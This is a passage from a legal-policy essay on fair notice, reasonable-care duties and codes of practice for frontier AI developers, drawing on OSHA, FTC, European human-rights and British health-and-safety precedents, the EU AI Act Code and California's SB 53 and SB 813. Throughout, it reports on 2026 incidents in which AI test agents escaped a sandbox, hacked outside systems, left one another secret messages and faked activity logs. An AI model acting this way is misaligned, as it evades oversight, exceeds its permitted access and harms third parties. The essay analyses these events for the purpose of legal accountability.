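No court has settled the argument. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law on 27 April. xAI had filed its complaint only 18 days earlier and had also accused the state of burdening interstate commerce, as HR Dive reported, so the order is weak evidence of how the vagueness claim would have fared. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, which gave the critics what they wanted without a ruling on the constitutional point. EPIC's *Colorado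 Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) counts the duty of care among the important safety requirements that the legislature removed, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists it among the "vague standards" that complicated compliance. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government.

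The speech argument would probably be harder to use against a duty to prevent catastrophes. Breaking into another company's servers with someone else's credentials is not expression, and neither is failing to monitor the agents that do it. A duty to make a chatbot refuse questions about pathogens comes closer to regulating speech, so a court might review that part of a safety law more strictly.

### Hazards that an industry recognises

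The General Duty Clause, the American workplace safety duty that OSHA enforces, has survived vagueness challenges from employers for decades. Congress limited the clause to "recognized" hazards, and courts have relied on that word to answer these challenges. Although the text names no hazards, an employer can learn what the clause requires from its industry's knowledge and its own experience.

*National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973) concerned a foreman who died after riding on the running board of a loader, a machine with no seat for a passenger. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a hazard counts as "recognised" if safety experts who know the industry commonly know about it, whether or not the particular employer does. It also held that OSHA must specify what the employer should have done differently. OSHA had not done so adequately, so the court threw out the charge.

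The same court considered a case with no trade practice to consult in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), because hardly anyone else employed people to work at close quarters with killer whales. After a killer whale killed a trainer at its Orlando park in 2010, SeaWorld argued that it could not have known that a general duty required it to keep trainers further away. Two of the three judges disagreed. SeaWorld's own incident reports and safety procedures showed that it recognised the danger, it already took extra precautions with that whale, and it could have anticipated having to extend measures it had adopted after earlier incidents. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the Labor Department had no authority to regulate the inherent risks of sports and entertainment shows.

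Frontier AI is more like SeaWorld's industry than like construction. It has very few companies and few outside standards, and most of what is known about the danger is in the companies' own files. *SeaWorld* suggests that a lack of settled industry practice does not excuse a company whose own documents describe the hazard.

### The data-security cases

The closest precedent for a reasonable-care duty on AI comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. Section 5 of its founding statute bans "unfair" business practices, a term Congress deliberately left open. The FTC interpreted this ban to require reasonable data security and sued companies that fell short, without first issuing a general rule defining reasonable security. As with AI, the technology changed quickly, and a company could be liable when criminals exploited its carelessness.

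Under the statute's test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This test resembles Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and neither specifies particular precautions.

**Wyndham.** Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, using similar methods. They stole data on hundreds of thousands of customers, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Justia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it which security measures it needed. It claimed a right to know the agency's interpretation of the law with "ascertainable certainty", a demanding standard that courts had applied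 in cases such as *General Electric v. EPA* (1995).

In that earlier case, General Electric had used solvent to clean toxic chemicals out of old electrical transformers, then distilled the solvent to recycle it. The Environmental Protection Agency interpreted its regulations as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The court accepted that interpretation as permissible but cancelled the fine. The regulations were unclear, and even the agency's offices had disagreed about them, so General Electric had no fair warning.

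The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Wyndham's case, explained why the hotel company could not use the same standard. When courts defer to an agency, the agency may choose any reasonable interpretation of a statute, even one stricter than a judge would have picked, so companies need clearer warning. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had issued nothing that deserved deference. The court therefore had to interpret the statute itself, as it would any other civil law. According to the decision, as quoted by the blog TeachPrivacy, a civil law that regulates business fails to give notice only if its standard is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

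According to Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*, Wyndham was entitled to notice of the general standard but not of specific security practices. On the facts alleged, the company had little reason to be surprised. The FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points in its network and of leaving some factory-set passwords unchanged. The agency had also published a guide to data security in 2007, before the first attack. Even if Wyndham initially thought its defences were adequate, it should have realised after the second break-in that they might not be.

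These facts were extreme, and the court assumed they were true because the case had not reached trial. The ruling offers less guidance on a company with decent but imperfect defences. Under its reasoning, though, the lenient test should apply when an attorney general sues under a reasonable-care AI statute, because the attorney general is asking a court to interpret the statute. New York's new AI office, by contrast, may write regulations, and a developer could demand clearer warning of what those mean. The strict test may become rarer in federal cases, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told federal courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

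The FTC had less success against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. Around 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including social security numbers and laboratory test codes. Tiversa, a data-security firm, found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get a copy of the file.

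The FTC's complaint against LabMD listed seven groups of security failures, such as inadequate staff training and outdated operating systems. An administrative judge dismissed it, finding no proof of substantial injury to consumers. In 2016 the agency's commissioners overruled him and rejected LabMD's argument about fair notice. They ordered the company, which had already stopped trading, to set up a security programme that met the FTC's standard of reasonableness. The order was to last at least twenty years.

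The Eleventh Circuit cancelled the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), deciding only that it was unenforceable. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, as Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains. They objected that the order required the company to replace its entire security programme with one that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court's remark that the order "says precious little" about how to do this.

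### A vague duty and a vague order

These decisions seem contradictory at first, because a court can decide whether a company's past security was reasonable but cannot order the company to have reasonable security in the future.

The explanation lies mostly in how courts enforce orders. Suppose the FTC had returned to court because LabMD lacked some particular safeguard. The agency's expert would have testified that reasonable security required it, and LabMD's expert that it did not. In an ordinary negligence case, the judge or jury picks the more convincing expert. But punishing someone for disobeying a court order requires clear and convincing evidence, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business advocacy group, notes that the Eleventh Circuit thought such proof impossible with a standard this vague. A judge could add the missing safeguard to the order, and do so again after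 each new dispute, but would gradually take over running the company's security. The Eleventh Circuit condemned this as "micromanaging", according to Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order*.

By this stage, the enforcer also has less excuse for vagueness. Unlike a legislature, which writes a general duty before it knows what will go wrong, an agency that has investigated a company for years knows exactly what went wrong and can tell the company to fix it. The court suggested that an order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce.

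Critics of the LabMD ruling reply that orders of this type usually contain some checkable steps, such as naming a responsible employee and commissioning regular outside assessments, and that the court could have kept those. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But it put most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements in doubt because they contained similar language, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The FTC later began writing specific safeguards into its orders, including encryption and yearly staff training.

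An attorney general who wins a case against an AI developer should do the same. An order to "take reasonable care when testing agents" would invite the same challenge that the FTC lost. An order to suspend any test within ten minutes of an alert that an agent has reached the internet would be much easier to enforce. If the company thought ten minutes was unreasonable, it could object before the judge signed the order.

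### Foreseeability in Europe

European law addresses fair notice through legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to foresee how the law will apply to them. For punishments, the main text is Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits convicting anyone of something that was not an offence when they did it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same guarantee and binds the AI Office. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, the European Court of Human Rights looks at its severity and purpose, whatever national law calls it. The court has treated a heavy competition fine as criminal, so a large fine under the AI Act might well count too.

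The leading case on vague laws is *Cantoni v. France* (1996). Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. A French court convicted him of breaking pharmacists' legal monopoly on selling medicines. He complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too imprecise for him to know what he could sell. Some lower courts had disagreed about whether products like his were medicines.

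The Strasbourg judges unanimously rejected Cantoni's complaint. They reasoned that laws written in general terms will always have grey areas, and that a law can be foreseeable even if people need a lawyer to understand it. They expected professionals, who are used to proceeding with caution in their work, to take special care in assessing its risks. The judges concluded that, with proper advice, Cantoni should have realised he ran a real risk of prosecution. The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning in 2008 when it rejected a complaint by the chemical company Evonik Degussa that the rules on cartel fines gave the European Commission too much discretion.

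Cantoni, a supermarket manager, was expected to take legal advice about vitamin C, so OpenAI and Google can certainly be expected to take it about systemic risk. But advice would help them less than it would have helped Cantoni. His lawyer could have warned him because France's highest court had already ruled consistently on what counted as a medicine. Nobody has yet litigated the meaning of "mitigate" in Article 55, so a developer's lawyers can only guess how far a provider has to go. The EU Code, which the next section examines, gives them clearer guidance.

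The European Court of Human Rights has also limited how vague an offence can be. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), Estonian courts had convicted the acting head of the state privatisation agency of misusing his office, partly because he had put state assets at risk. The court found a breach of Article 7 because the criteria for "significant damage" were so broad and vague that he could not have foreseen his conviction. The AI Office should take note of this case, because it too may want to punish a provider for creating a risk that never led to a measurable loss.

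### A risk the developer named and a risk nobody described

A developer could hardly claim that it lacked fair notice if its published framework warned that agents might escape from a test environment and its staff let a test continue after an alert showed that agents had reached the internet. It would have known of the danger as well as SeaWorld did, and it would have had the kind of warning that Wyndham got from its second break-in. In Europe it would have to explain why it ignored a risk that its own specialists had identified, which is hard for a professional to do under *Cantoni*.

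The developer could still object that a framework lists a risk without settling how much care is enough. This objection is fair if the developer responded to the alert and the dispute is over whether it did enough. Under the approach in *National Realty*, the state would have to name the step that the developer should have taken. The objection does not help a developer that took no steps.

If courts treated a framework as the measure of reasonable care, developers would have one more reason to write vague frameworks. Courts usually avoid this by treating a company's internal rules as evidence of what was reasonable, but not every breach as negligence. The developer in this example still had notice, whatever the effect on incentives.

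A developer might test its model by the best methods available and ask outside experts to look for problems, and the model might still cause harm in a way that nobody had described. The fair-notice objection is sound in this case, but the developer has little need for a constitutional argument, because negligence law requires precautions only against risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A court applying that standard properly should find that the developer took reasonable care.

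The word "reasonable", which critics complain about most, therefore protects this developer. Stricter duties could leave the developer worse off, as SB 1047's release ban might have done. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate "possible systemic risks" and sets no express limit on what they must foresee. Legal certainty would be a strong argument for reading such a limit into the article before the AI Office fined anyone over a danger that no expert had suspected.

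A developer that did little testing is in a weaker position, because both SB 1047 and Article 55 require developers to look for risks. It cannot use ignorance of a risk as a defense if ordinary testing would have revealed that risk.

Most real cases will fall between these two, and the outcome will depend heavily on how broadly the court describes the risk. Many people had warned that AI agents might escape human control, but far fewer had described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organising an attack through a message board they had built themselves. Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when one fell in and exploded. Britain's highest court held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp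 were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In General Duty Clause cases, however, OSHA has to define the hazard precisely enough to tell the employer what it could have controlled. "Loss of control over AI" would probably be too broad, while "agents reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been closed" would probably be narrow enough.

On that description, OpenAI's objection grows weaker over the summer of 2026. In late May, when one team first noticed the agents' behaviour, the company could plausibly have said that it did not yet understand it. After the shutdown of 5 July, it would have had difficulty saying so. By then the company knew what it had to guard against, though a court would still have to decide whether the changes it made before resuming testing were adequate.

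Other developers have been on notice since 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and none can plausibly claim that this kind of escape is unheard of. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept the incident secret, a rival whose agents did the same thing a year later could still have argued that nobody had described the risk.

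## The EU code of practice and British approved codes

A developer cannot be sure how much mitigation Article 55 requires. A code of practice turns this general duty into a list of specific measures that the company can follow and an outsider can check, such as having a written plan for the risk of cyberattacks, testing the model before release, and making someone in the company responsible for acting on the results. How much this helps depends on how the law treats companies that follow the list and companies that don't.

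### How a British approved code works

Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, approve codes that give "practical guidance" on the Act's general duties or on more detailed regulations. The HSE can write a code itself or approve all or part of someone else's. Before approving a code, it must consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate and get a minister's consent. The Robens committee had expected industry to do much of the drafting, but the regulator has usually produced a draft and then asked for comments.

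L8, the approved code on legionella, is a typical example. Legionella bacteria multiply in warm water, and breathing in contaminated droplets can cause a severe form of pneumonia. The current edition, HSE's *Legionnaires’ disease. The control of legionella bacteria in water systems* (2013), gives code status to five topics, including risk assessment, the scheme for controlling the bacteria, and the role of a competent "responsible person". HSE moved the technical detail into separate guidance, which has less legal force and can be changed without asking a minister. The guidance includes temperatures that a caretaker can check with a thermometer, such as 60°C or above for stored hot water.

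Breaking a code is not an offence, but under section 17 it can decide a criminal trial. If HSE prosecutes a landlord for exposing tenants to legionella and proves that the landlord ignored a part of L8 relevant to the charge, the court must treat that point as proved unless the landlord shows that it met the legal requirement in some other way. Howes Percival's *Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice*, a law firm's guide, warns that the alternative would have to be "every bit as effective" as the code. The statutory test is slightly less strict, because the defendant has to meet the legal duty rather than match the code, but a defendant with noticeably weaker precautions would struggle to show that it had done so.

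In October 2024 a court in Liverpool fined Sanctuary Housing Association £900,000 for its handling of the water system at one of its properties. According to HSE's *Residents put at risk of deadly disease as company fined £900k*, residents kept using "grossly contaminated water", although none fell ill. The charge was under section 3, the general duty to people who are not employees. In a presentation on the case, Rideout (2025) compared Sanctuary's arrangements with L8 and pointed out that Sanctuary had not appointed a trained and competent responsible person. Sanctuary pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to apply section 17. The section may well have most of its effect through guilty pleas, because a defendant that ignored the code and has no alternative to show gains little from a trial.

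HSE (2024) tells businesses that if they follow a code, they "will be doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters it covers, although the Act itself gives no such assurance. HSE says only that businesses following its ordinary guidance will "normally" be doing enough. In a 1994 review of its own rules, the regulator admitted that many businesses wrongly believed optional guidance was binding.

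### What the EU Code contains

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and allows it to invite providers, national authorities, researchers and campaign groups to help write them. The Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the EU Code. About a thousand people took part, and model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

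Three weeks later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate, meaning that in their view it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and providers can use it to show compliance. The Act as passed in 2024 also described a stronger step than an adequacy assessment, in which the Commission gives a code "general validity" through a formal legal act.

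Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, deal with Article 53, which applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55. A provider that signs it commits to:

- write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date;
- examine four risks for every model (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and look for others;
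- test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in most cases with independent outside evaluators;
- define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable, and justify the choice;
- install safeguards, and protect the model itself against theft;
- send the AI Office a report on each model when it goes on the market;
- make particular people responsible for managing the risks, report serious incidents and keep records.

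If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, then assess the risk again.

Each provider proposes its own acceptable levels of risk, which determine how strict the Code's requirements are in practice. The Code therefore sets out how to mitigate a risk but not when a provider has done enough. L8's drafters could cite a temperature at which legionella dies, but nobody knows of a comparable figure for AI models, so the Code's drafters could hardly have included one. A signatory must still defend the levels it chooses to a regulator, which SB 53 does not require.

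OpenAI has signed the Code, so the Hugging Face incident shows how the chapter might apply. Loss of control is one of the four listed risks, and a signatory must revisit its risk assessment when it has good reason to think it no longer holds. Agents reached the internet without permission in late May, which seems like a good reason. It is less clear that the chapter covered the unreleased research model, because the Act may not cover in-house models.

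| | British approved code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Usually HSE, which then consults | Independent chairs, with providers, researchers and campaign groups |
| Who approves it | HSE, with a minister's consent | The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate |
| How it changes | HSE consults and obtains consent again | The AI Office encourages reviews, which the Commission expects at least every two years |
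| Whom it affects | Every duty holder whose work it covers | Providers that sign, and indirectly those that don't |
| What following it earns | HSE's assurance that the duty holder is doing enough on the matters covered | A recognised way to show compliance |
| What departing from it costs | At a criminal trial, the defendant must show that it complied in another way | The provider must show the Commission adequate alternative means |

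### Signing the Code, or refusing to

Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

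Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This applies to xAI for its duties on documentation and copyright, and to Meta for every duty that covers its models. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so even a company that rejected the Code may have to answer questions based on it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission also uses the guidelines to promise signatories more trust and to warn other providers to expect more frequent and detailed requests for information.

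This puts less pressure on companies than section 17 does. A British court can convict a company partly because it departed from a code and couldn't show an alternative. A provider that hasn't signed the EU Code has to explain itself to its supervisor, but the Commission would probably still have to prove that the provider breached Article 55 itself before fining it for doing so. Signatories also get less protection than companies that follow a British approved code. The EU Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, whereas HSE's assurance about approved codes has no such caveat.

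Signing can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. It sets no fixed discount and does not say that the commitments must count in the provider's favour. A signatory that made an honest mistake while following the Code could reasonably ask for a lower fine, but one that ignored its commitments should find it harder, because its signature would show that it knew what to do.

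The same article mentions another kind of commitment, under Article 93(3). Christoph explains that a provider can offer such commitments to the Commission during talks over a systemic risk the Commission has identified. The Commission can then make them legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. A promise in the Code is not binding in that way, and making one does not end an investigation.

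### Harmonised standards

Under the AI Act, the Code was expected to give way eventually to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They take legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the Commission must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider that relies on the Code has to make its own case, and the Commission decides how convincing it is.

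No harmonised standard for Article 55 appears to exist yet. The standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that work is late. In May 2026 Christoph described a proposal to postpone the duties on high-risk systems because the standards might not be ready. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models will therefore probably depend on the Code for several more years.

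The delay may do some good. A presumption of conformity is appropriate when engineers know a method works, as they do for a pressure valve or an electrical plug. Specialists still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model could escape its developer's control, and a standard written now could require the regulator to accept a test that later turns out to miss the danger.

### When published guidance proves too lax

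The best-known British case on relying on official guidance is *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), which arose from the knitting factories of the English Midlands. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code that limited noise to 90 decibels over an eight-hour working day. The department warned in the code that keeping to the limit would not remove all risk of hearing loss. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire factory at 15, spent eighteen years in noise of about 85 decibels, and lost some of her hearing. The UK Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that her employer had not been negligent.

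The noise code was older than the 1974 Act and this was a civil claim, so section 17 did not apply. The court asked what a reasonable and prudent employer would have done. By 1976 an employer that looked into the matter could have estimated the risk below 90 decibels. But the official limit was clear, and factory inspectors treated it as the standard. The majority held that an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s, when European plans for stricter rules became widely known. The court also allowed them two years to introduce protection, so they could not be liable before 1990, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary. The two dissenting judges would have made them liable from the late 1970s, reasoning that employers should have known of the danger and could have provided ear protectors at modest cost.

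Lord Dyson, one of the majority, said that following a code would not protect an employer if, for example, interested parties had lobbied heavily to lower its standards or it had fallen behind the science. The same was true if workers, employers and lawmakers in the field had all come to accept the danger as inevitable.

The court held that two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, lost the code's protection and could be liable from 1985, five years before average employers. By the beginning of 1983 both understood that noise below the limit could damage some workers' hearing. Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer had recommended ear protectors for anyone exposed to more than 85 decibels. The company had also opposed a stricter European limit because of the cost, without claiming that the noise was harmless. Guy Warwick, a small firm where nobody seems to have heard of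 the code, could be liable only from the later date. The trial judge conceded that it was "not attractive" for firms that took noise seriously to end up worse off than firms that "wallow in relative ignorance".

Frontier developers resemble Courtaulds much more than Guy Warwick, because they employ people to study the dangers of their models and they help write the standards. If a developer's own tests showed that measures meeting the EU Code did not contain its agents, it could not safely rely on compliance with the Code as a defence to negligence. American courts would probably agree. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for sending them to sea without working radios, although few competitors carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

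The rule in *Baker* gives a company a reason not to investigate, because a developer that never tests for a danger cannot have "greater than average knowledge" of it. A duty to look for risks, such as the one in Article 55, removes most of the advantage of not testing. SB 53 is weaker here because it sets no standard for a developer's risk assessment.

The case also casts some doubt on how strict "reasonably practicable" is. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer could refuse a precaution only if the burden was at least substantially disproportionate to the risk. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on the statutory words. His criticism seems to apply even more strongly to the "gross disproportion" test in *Edwards*. HSE still uses the *Edwards* test in its guidance, so the remark has not changed much in practice, but a defendant could quote it.

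### SB 813 and safe harbours

American lawmakers have sometimes offered companies more legal protection than British or European codes do, through safe harbours. A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it followed a stated standard or passed a stated check. Ohio's safe harbour for data security, in place since 2018, gives a business a defence to certain claims after a data breach if it had a written security programme that followed a recognised framework.

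California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour for AI. Under the May 2025 version, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations would have certified AI models. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption would have applied to claims for personal injury or property damage if the model was certified when the injury happened.

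The presumption might have made little difference, since a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. But jurors might have given a state-backed certificate a lot of weight, and the prospect of facing one in court might have discouraged people with good but expensive cases from suing.

The legislature dropped the presumption. By mid-2026 the bill would have created a state commission, and California State Assembly committee staff described two standards that the commission was to write, one covering compliance with California law and the other recognising systems that went well beyond it. The legislature also dropped both standards.

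Governor Newsom signed what was left on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. The text also says two things about liability:

- The Act does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard under it.
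- If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

So outside verification has very little legal effect. Even without this law, a court hearing a negligence case would probably have let a developer mention its audit, and the jury remains free to ignore the audit. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result. A developer could use the audit to show that it took safety seriously, but an injured person could use it to show that the developer had been warned. The clause would not apply in a state lawsuit that alleges no harm, such as one over a developer's failure to follow its framework under SB 53.

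It may also be unclear which audits count. Most of the signed text concerns the auditors, including their expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, but the Act does not specify what an AI model would have to do to pass. The first useful standards could be years away.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, still regards it as an important step. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first law of its kind in the country and describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. BSA, a trade association for software companies, had objected in August that SB 813 risked "prematurely privileging particular methodologies" before anyone knew which worked. That objection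 would have been strong against the 2025 version but is weaker against the signed law, which gives an audit no fixed legal value, though customers and insurers may come to expect one anyway.

### Certainty, capture and ageing codes

A good code answers much of the complaint about fair notice, because companies can read it before they act. It can also reach companies that would never read the statute. HSE's *Evaluation of HSC's ACOP and guidance "Legionnaires disease"* reports that most survey respondents were satisfied with the new format of the 2000 edition of L8 and found the code easy to understand. But only 979 of about 6,000 questionnaires were returned, and people who had never opened the code were presumably less likely to reply. As Guy Warwick shows, some companies never hear of the guidance meant for them.

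Uptake should be easier in AI, where there are few enough companies for the regulator to contact each one. Most of the large developers signed the EU Code within weeks of its publication, even though signing was voluntary. Capture is a bigger worry, because the few companies that have to follow a code also employ many of the people who know enough to write it. L8 applies to so many landlords, hotels, hospitals and factories that none of them could dominate the drafting, whereas the EU Code's safety chapter applies to perhaps a dozen companies. SB 813 requires its working groups to include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies. Those companies may object to a standard that suits only one of them, but they all benefit from a weak one.

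Lord Dyson's exception for codes weakened by lobbying offers some protection against this, but only after someone has been hurt and can show how lobbying weakened the code. Drafters could help by publishing each draft and their reasons for weakening it. The chairs of the EU Code published their drafts, so a court could at least see which commitments were removed.

Codes also age. HSE published editions of L8 in 1991, 1995, 2000 and 2013, and still listed the 2013 edition as current in 2026. SHP's *Revised legionella ACoP to provide ‘greater clarity’* (2013) reports that the last revision followed a wider review of safety law and went through consultation, HSE's board and a minister. Such a long gap between revisions is tolerable for bacteria in water pipes, which behave much as they did in 2013. But a code can fall behind when knowledge advances, as the noise code did. In 1975 an official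 committee advised the government to reconsider the 90-decibel limit at regular intervals, but the limit remained the British standard until 1990. The European Commission proposed a stricter limit in 1982 and withdrew it two years later, after industry reacted with dismay.

AI changes much faster than either of these fields, and the EU Code could become badly out of date even with a review every two years. HSE's division of L8 suggests a partial remedy. Duties that change slowly, such as appointing a competent person and reviewing the controls, can stay in a code that is hard to amend, while test methods and technical thresholds go into guidance that the regulator can replace in weeks. The guidance would have less legal force, but this is better than strictly enforcing an outdated threshold.

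The noise code also encouraged employers to do the minimum. It described its limits as the maximum acceptable levels, not as desirable ones, yet almost everyone in the industry treated 90 decibels as the target. The trial judge found that none of the employers in the case had asked which of their own workers were at risk, or how great the risk was. The EU Code is less likely to have this effect, because it makes each provider assess its own model and sets no number that providers could treat as a target. However, this also gives providers less certainty.

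Section 17 handles this tension better than a full safe harbour would. A company that departs from an approved code has to justify doing so, which gives the code weight, but the general duty still applies to dangers the code doesn't mention. Companies can also use a better method than the drafters knew about. A safe harbour for every company that met a published standard would have protected Courtaulds after 1983, when its own medical officer was recommending ear protectors for workers for whom the official limit didn't require them.

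## How an enforcer learns what a developer has done

A factory inspector can see that a machine has no guard, but an inspector could not have judged OpenAI's precautions by walking through its offices in June 2026. The evidence of what a developer did about a risk is in test logs, alerts and staff messages, nearly all of which belong to the company. An enforcer sees this evidence only if the company reports an incident, officials have the power to demand or inspect records, an outside auditor examines them, or an employee comes forward.

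### Accidents and near misses

Under *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (RIDDOR), British employers must notify the authorities of a death, a serious injury or a "dangerous occurrence" by the quickest practicable means, and normally send a full report within 10 days. HSE's *Reporting accidents and incidents at work* describes dangerous occurrences as "incidents with the potential to cause harm", so an employer may have to report one even if nobody was hurt.

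The regulations list these events one by one. Three of them come close to what can go wrong when a developer tests an AI model:

- an incident that released, or could have released, a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness;
- the activation of an oil well's blow-out preventer after normal controls fail, even if the preventer works;
- a fault in breathing apparatus during a test just before use, if it would have put the user at significant risk.

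Other entries have thresholds that exclude trivial events. For example, a spill of flammable liquid in the open air counts only if it is at least 500 kilograms. According to Pinsent Masons' *Workplace incidents and fatalities*, the reports let authorities see where and how risks arise and decide whether to investigate.

RIDDOR's main weakness is that it depends on employers to report themselves. HSE has estimated that they report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should. They probably report a smaller proportion of near misses, because there is no injured worker to complain.

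### The incident that did not count in California

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
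- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last of these covers near misses. An earlier draft was broader, but the legislature limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this narrowing among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

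At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* claims that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

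One can reasonably argue that the deception category did apply. According to Mission Local's account of the METR and Redwood investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The category also requires an increase in catastrophic risk, which is harder to show because SB 53 reserves that term for harm on a very large scale. The state could argue that agents able to break into another company's live systems had made a cyberattack on that scale more likely. OpenAI could reply that the actual damage was tiny by comparison. Snow's answer is defensible, but the statute doesn't require it.

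If he is right, the public depends on companies to volunteer this kind of information. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached real organisations during tests, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those breaches either. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Other deadlines and definitions

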